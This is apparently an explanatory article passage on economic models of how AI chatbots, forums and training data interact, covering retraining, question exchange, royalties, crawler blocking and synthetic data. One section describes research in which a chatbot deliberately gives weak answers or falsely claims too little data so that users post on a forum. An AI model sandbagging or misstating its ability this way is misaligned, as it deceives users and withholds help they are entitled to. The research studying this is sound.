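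Suppose a freshly trained chatbot is worth 3 to each user, and its value halves every round until the firm retrains it. A forum that everyone uses is worth 1, and an empty forum is worth nothing. Everyone tries the chatbot in the first round. After that, each person uses whichever service was worth more in the previous round.

| Round | Value of the chatbot | Total so far with the chatbot | Total so far if everyone had stayed on the forum |
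|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 5.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 5.63 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 5.81 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 5.91 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 5.99 | 10 |

From the third round, the chatbot is worth less to users than a busy forum, but nobody goes back, because anyone who returned alone would find no one there to answer. The firm never pays for retraining because it keeps all its users anyway. By the sixth round, users are worse off overall. If the firm had retrained every round, they would have received a total of 18 by then.

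The harm depends on users being stuck with the chatbot. In another example, people choose less predictably and some return to the forum as the chatbot becomes outdated. The firm then earns the most by training in seven of 20 rounds, and users are better off than they would be with the forum alone.

Taitler and Ben-Porat suggest that a regulator could limit how long a firm goes without retraining. In the example above, requiring retraining at least every five rounds would be enough. A ban on training with forum posts would do the opposite by forcing the firm onto the schedule that harms users. It would help only if the forum's users all returned together.

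The model leaves out part of the feedback loop, because retraining always restores the chatbot to full quality even if nobody has posted for years. It also has only one AI firm, whereas a real firm that let its chatbot become outdated would lose users to a rival. Many chatbots now also look up current pages when they answer.

### A chatbot that declines questions

In *Selective Response Strategies for GenAI*, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025) later modeled a chatbot that can learn about a new subject only from questions that people take to the forum. They asked whether the firm might gain by withholding good answers at first, either by claiming to have too little data or by deliberately giving a weak answer, so that people post on the forum and the firm can train on the replies.

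In their example, a forum answer is always worth 0.5. The chatbot's answer is worth 1 − *e*^(−0.3D), where D is the number of rounds' worth of questions the forum has received, so its value starts at zero and rises as people post. The example compares a firm that always answers with one that stays silent for the first four of ten rounds. The figures below are calculated from their equations, with one round's questions counted as 1.

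| | Always answers | Silent for four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users the chatbot answers in round 5 | 71% | 88% |
| Share of users the chatbot answers in round 10 | 88% | 92% |
| Questions posted to the forum, rounds 1 to 4 | 2.97 | 4.00 |
| Questions posted to the forum, rounds 5 to 10 | 1.12 | 0.59 |
| Questions posted to the forum, all rounds | 4.09 | 4.59 |

Silence raises the firm's revenue by about 5% and users' total benefit by about 8%. Users gain because some would have accepted poor early answers from the chatbot, and they later get better ones.

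The forum receives 12% more questions over the ten rounds, but only about half as many once the firm starts answering, because the chatbot has learned more. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that holding back in one round always leads to more data afterwards, and to at least as many people using the chatbot in every later round. A forum that receives a burst of questions about each new programming library and then loses them may find it hard to keep regular contributors.

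In the analysis, selective response sometimes benefits the firm and harms users, and sometimes does the reverse. A regulator could require the chatbot to stay silent while it is clearly worse than the forum, and users would benefit if the firm also promised to keep it silent until it had improved enough.

Competition is the most serious practical problem, as the researchers acknowledge. If Claude declined a question about a new library, the user could ask ChatGPT, and Anthropic would lose a customer without the forum gaining a post. All the AI firms might benefit from extra posts, but none would want to be the one that declines questions. The model also assumes that the forum's answers stay equally good when fewer people use it, whereas the Braess model's result depends on the assumption that they get worse.

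### Exchanging questions instead of money

In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) propose an alternative to payment in which an AI firm answers its users but sends its hardest questions to a forum. They fear that volunteers will feel exploited and leave if they see their site taking money for their unpaid answers, and research on paying volunteers gives this some support. They also argue that a forum dependent on an AI firm's money may gradually start serving the firm's interests. They don't rule out payment altogether.

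The exchange doesn't fully resolve either objection. A volunteer who answers a question submitted by an AI firm still improves the firm's product without pay, which is what angered many Stack Overflow users. A forum that relied on one firm for much of its activity could also lose its independence without receiving any money.

The exchange takes place in rounds:

1. The AI firm collects questions that its model handles badly, such as ones where users seemed dissatisfied with the answer.
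2. It submits a small selection to the forum. It keeps the rest private, because a full list would reveal its model's weaknesses.
3. The forum publishes the questions it likes, up to a limit, and doesn't have to disclose how it chooses.
4. Volunteers answer. The forum gains activity, and the firm gains expert answers for training.
5. The firm uses the forum's past decisions to predict which questions it will accept next.

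Fono and colleagues evaluate the scheme by comparing it with an ideal case in which both sides reveal everything and together choose the set of questions that maximises the product of their benefits. This rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It favours sets that benefit both sides, because the product is zero if either side gets nothing. Each side's utility recovery rate is the benefit it actually receives divided by its benefit in the ideal case. If the forum would have received 10 and gets 7, its rate is 70%.

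Finding the ideal set would take too long with thousands of questions, so the researchers used three faster methods that find good sets. They compared each side's result with the best that any of these methods gave it. Since no single set gives both sides their best result, this comparison probably makes the reported rates too low.

A simulation tested the scheme on 396,408 questions posted on five Stack Exchange sites (Stack Overflow, Mathematics, Ubuntu, English and LaTeX) between July 2024 and July 2025. Three small open models represented the AI firm. Each week the firm could submit 100 questions and the forum could publish 50. The firm's benefit from a question was its perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts its wording, and the forum's benefit was the number of page views. The forum predicted views with a classifier trained to recognise popular questions, and accepted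 only questions that the classifier confidently predicted would be popular.

Perplexity and page views were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.064. A firm that submits only questions with high perplexity for its model will therefore often choose ones that few people want to read.

| How the AI firm chooses questions | AI firm's share of its ideal benefit | Forum's share of its ideal benefit |
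|---|---|---|
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |
| Highest perplexity | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Perplexity multiplied by the chance of acceptance | 51–63% | 58–70% |

When the firm took the forum's preferences into account in choosing which questions to submit, it gained about 26% to 34% more than when it submitted its most puzzling questions, because the forum rejected fewer questions. The forum's benefit more than doubled. Questions that scored highly for both sides were often about new AI programming tools, which many people wanted to read about and which the models had not seen in training.

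The researchers also retrained the forum's classifier every quarter, because one trained only at the start was worse than guessing by the end of the year.

These results come from one simulated firm and one simulated forum over one year. If there were several AI firms, each might change its questions in response to the others, and with several forums, a firm that one rejected could go to another. Fono and colleagues also add up each question's benefits separately, although two similar questions would divide the same readers.

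Their measures of value are weaker still. Page views measure how often a question is read, but forums are losing people who answer. A question can have high perplexity because it is new or because it is badly written. One of the researchers' examples of a high-perplexity question is titled "GitHub uploaded file output trouble".

The simulation also can't show whether volunteers would answer an AI firm's questions, because it used only questions that people had already posted for their own reasons. On a real forum, the person who asks can explain what they tried and confirm that an answer worked. A chatbot user may have left before a volunteer replies, and may not want the question published. Fifty questions a week would be about 217 a month, more than a fifth of the number Stack Overflow now receives monthly but a tiny fraction of the number it received at its peak.

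### What royalties and access limits would do

Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, compare letting AI firms use creators' work for free with requiring them to buy it from each creator. They find that both lead to too little good work, in the second case because a dominant buyer holds the price down.

Suppose each unit of a creator's effort is worth 1 to the AI firm, and effort *h* costs her *h*²/2. The best amount of effort for society is 1, where the last bit of effort costs what it is worth. To get effort *h*, the firm has to pay *h* for every unit, or *h*² in total. Its profit is *h* − *h*², which is highest when *h* is 0.5, so it buys half the amount that is best for society.

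Creators whose work resembles everyone else's lose less than original creators do. In a large market of similar creators, effort reaches about 79% of the best amount, while the effort of the most original creators stays near 50%. Dai and colleagues call this the "originality penalty". On a forum, it would fall on someone who answers obscure questions that nobody else can.

Their remedy is an intermediary that bargains collectively for all creators and pays more for original work, much like the data unions that Vincent and colleagues proposed. They assume that the intermediary knows how much effort each creator makes and has no interests of its own. Their case against free use also doesn't transfer well to forums, because creators in the model work only for money and stop entirely when AI firms pay nothing, whereas forum volunteers have always written without pay.

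Royalties can also change how a platform treats its contributors. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform that sells creators' work beside AI content trained on it, as some stock photography sites do. Suppose one photographer's pictures have a quality of 0.6 and another's 0.5, each gets half the revenue from her sales, and staying on the platform costs her 5% of her quality score. If the platform pays nothing for training, the equations give these market shares:

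| | No payment for training | Required payment for training |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who choose AI images | 62% | 97.5% |
| Customers who buy from the better photographer | 24% | 2.5% |
| Customers who buy from the other photographer | 14% | 0% |
| Income of the other photographer | 0.025 | 0.134 |

The AI images are equally good and cost the same whether or not the platform pays for training data. If it doesn't pay, it has to keep the weaker photographer's pictures selling, or she will leave and take her training data with her. If it does pay her, it can raise the price of photographers' pictures, and she will stay even if hers stop selling. Luo and colleagues find that requiring payment raises creators' earnings and the total gain to everyone, but leaves consumers worse off.

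Forum contributors don't sell their posts, but many want readers. If payments were enough to keep contributors, a platform would have less reason to lead readers to their posts. But small payments probably couldn't replace readers as a reason for volunteers to post.

Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, study platforms that give part of their AI revenue to creators who let the AI use their work. They identify conditions under which every creator agrees to share. They also find a connection to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated.

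Access limits have a different effect in Peyronnet's (2026) model in *When Search Eats the Web*. Websites earn money from visitors, and an AI search engine keeps a fraction *e* of each page's value by answering directly. A site of quality θ earns *r*(1 − *e*)θ if it stays open. If it blocks the crawler, at a cost of κ, it earns ωθ − κ from subscriptions or licences.

Suppose *r* is 1, ω is 0.6 and κ is 0.2. No site blocks the engine until the engine keeps more than 60% of the value. At 80%, every site with a quality above 0.5 blocks it. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality of the pages still open falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The best sites block first because they can earn more elsewhere, while blocking costs every site the same.

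If the engine keeps still more, the remaining sites may earn too little to replace pages as they go out of date, and the open web could disappear. Competition pushes search engines towards that point, because each one keeps the gain from its own direct answers but bears only part of the damage.

The model fits Reddit better than a hobby forum because Reddit can sell licences. A hobby forum can't, so it has little to gain from blocking. The model also assumes that money pays for new content. A forum's volunteers don't depend on advertising income, although its servers may.

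*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a model by Yang and Zhang (2025) in which generous fair use benefits society when training data are abundant but backfires when new human work is scarce. For forums, this means the supply of new posts matters only if AI firms still need them.

### Whether AI firms still need new posts

Questions on Stack Overflow fell sharply after 2022, while AI coding tools went from suggesting lines of code to completing whole tasks. The loop predicts that losing new posts would hurt models, at least on new software, but they have kept improving. AI firms have found other ways to train them, especially in programming.

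**Synthetic data**, meaning text that AI models write for training, made up 40% of the main training mix for Phi-4, a small model that Microsoft released in December 2024. Microsoft still needed people's posts, because it generated much of the synthetic text from web passages and collected questions from forums and question-and-answer sites. But an archive can serve this purpose for years without new posts.

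A model trained repeatedly on its own output can become less accurate and less varied, which researchers call model collapse. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) combines this effect with people's choices between working themselves, leaving the work to AI and doing nothing. The damage depends on how much AI text returns to training. In experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that models avoided collapse when developers added synthetic text to the original human data instead of replacing that data. Collapse is therefore a stronger reason to keep the old human archive than to buy new posts.

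Conversations with users give AI firms something like a private forum. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with consumer accounts to let it train on their chats and coding sessions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that by July 2025 people sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, of which 4.2% concerned programming, or more than 100 million a day.

Unlike a good forum answer, a chat often doesn't show whether the advice worked, because the user may leave without saying. Coding tools can observe more. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, reported in September 2025 that it had trained its suggestion model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them.

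Developers can also let a computer check the answers. For *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang and colleagues automatically inserted bugs into 128 open-source projects to produce 50,000 repair tasks. The projects' own tests show whether a model has fixed the bug, so nobody has to write a solution. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a model invent its own programming problems, which a computer checked by running the code. The method needed no new human examples, but it still depended on the human text from which the starting model had learned to program.

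These methods work best where a program can test the answer. A program can't test whether a heat pump is noisy at night or how people felt after an operation. Someone has to report it, and Reddit's users do so every day. AI products also need current posts for retrieval, even if their models no longer learn much from them. Reddit's "other revenue" has kept growing, which suggests that buyers still want something they can't get from their own users.

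### What a smaller need does to bargaining power

A forum's bargaining power depends on how cheaply an AI firm can replace its posts. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon et al., 2025) models a publisher whose content an AI firm can either buy or replace by hiring experts. In one example, serving all the users is worth 1, and replacing all the publisher's content costs the AI firm 0.32. If the publisher shares nothing, the firm hires the experts and takes all the publisher's visitors. If the publisher shares 68% of its content, the firm no longer gains by hiring experts, and the publisher keeps 32% of the visitors.

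Sharing is worthwhile for the publisher even when it has to pay the AI firm 0.1 per unit to take the content, because it ends up with 0.252 instead of nothing. This reverses the usual view that the AI firm should pay the publisher, but the result depends on the model assuming that the AI firm accepts everything the publisher offers.

AI firms already spend heavily on experts. Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and check training material, said in October 2025 that it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day. Reddit's "other revenue" comes to about $0.5 million a day. AI firms still want human knowledge, but they can now order the particular knowledge they lack instead of buying whatever volunteers post.

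Suppose an AI firm could pay an expert $50 to write and check an answer to a programming question. Replacing the answers to 1,000 questions a month would then cost $600,000 a year, about 0.5% of Stack Overflow's revenue in the year to March 2025. Stack Overflow could charge more for its archive, votes and convenient access, but new answers alone would give it little power to demand a high price.

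Specialist forums may do better if they act together. Peyronnet cites research finding that publishers' opt-outs did not reduce models' general knowledge but did reduce their specialised knowledge when the main publishers in a field withdrew. A forum of heat-pump installers may hold experience that no test can generate, but AI firms can easily ignore one small forum.

The cooperative schemes also weaken as AI firms need forum content less. Selective response benefits a firm only if it gains more from what it learns on the forum than it loses by turning users away, and the question exchange relies on the firm wanting volunteers' answers. A firm that can learn from its own customers has less reason to take part in either, unless a law or contract requires it.

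The need for community content will probably shrink least for small developers, because they have few users to learn from and can't hire thousands of experts. Stack Overflow's old archive was open to all of them, while conversations with a chatbot stay with the company that runs it.
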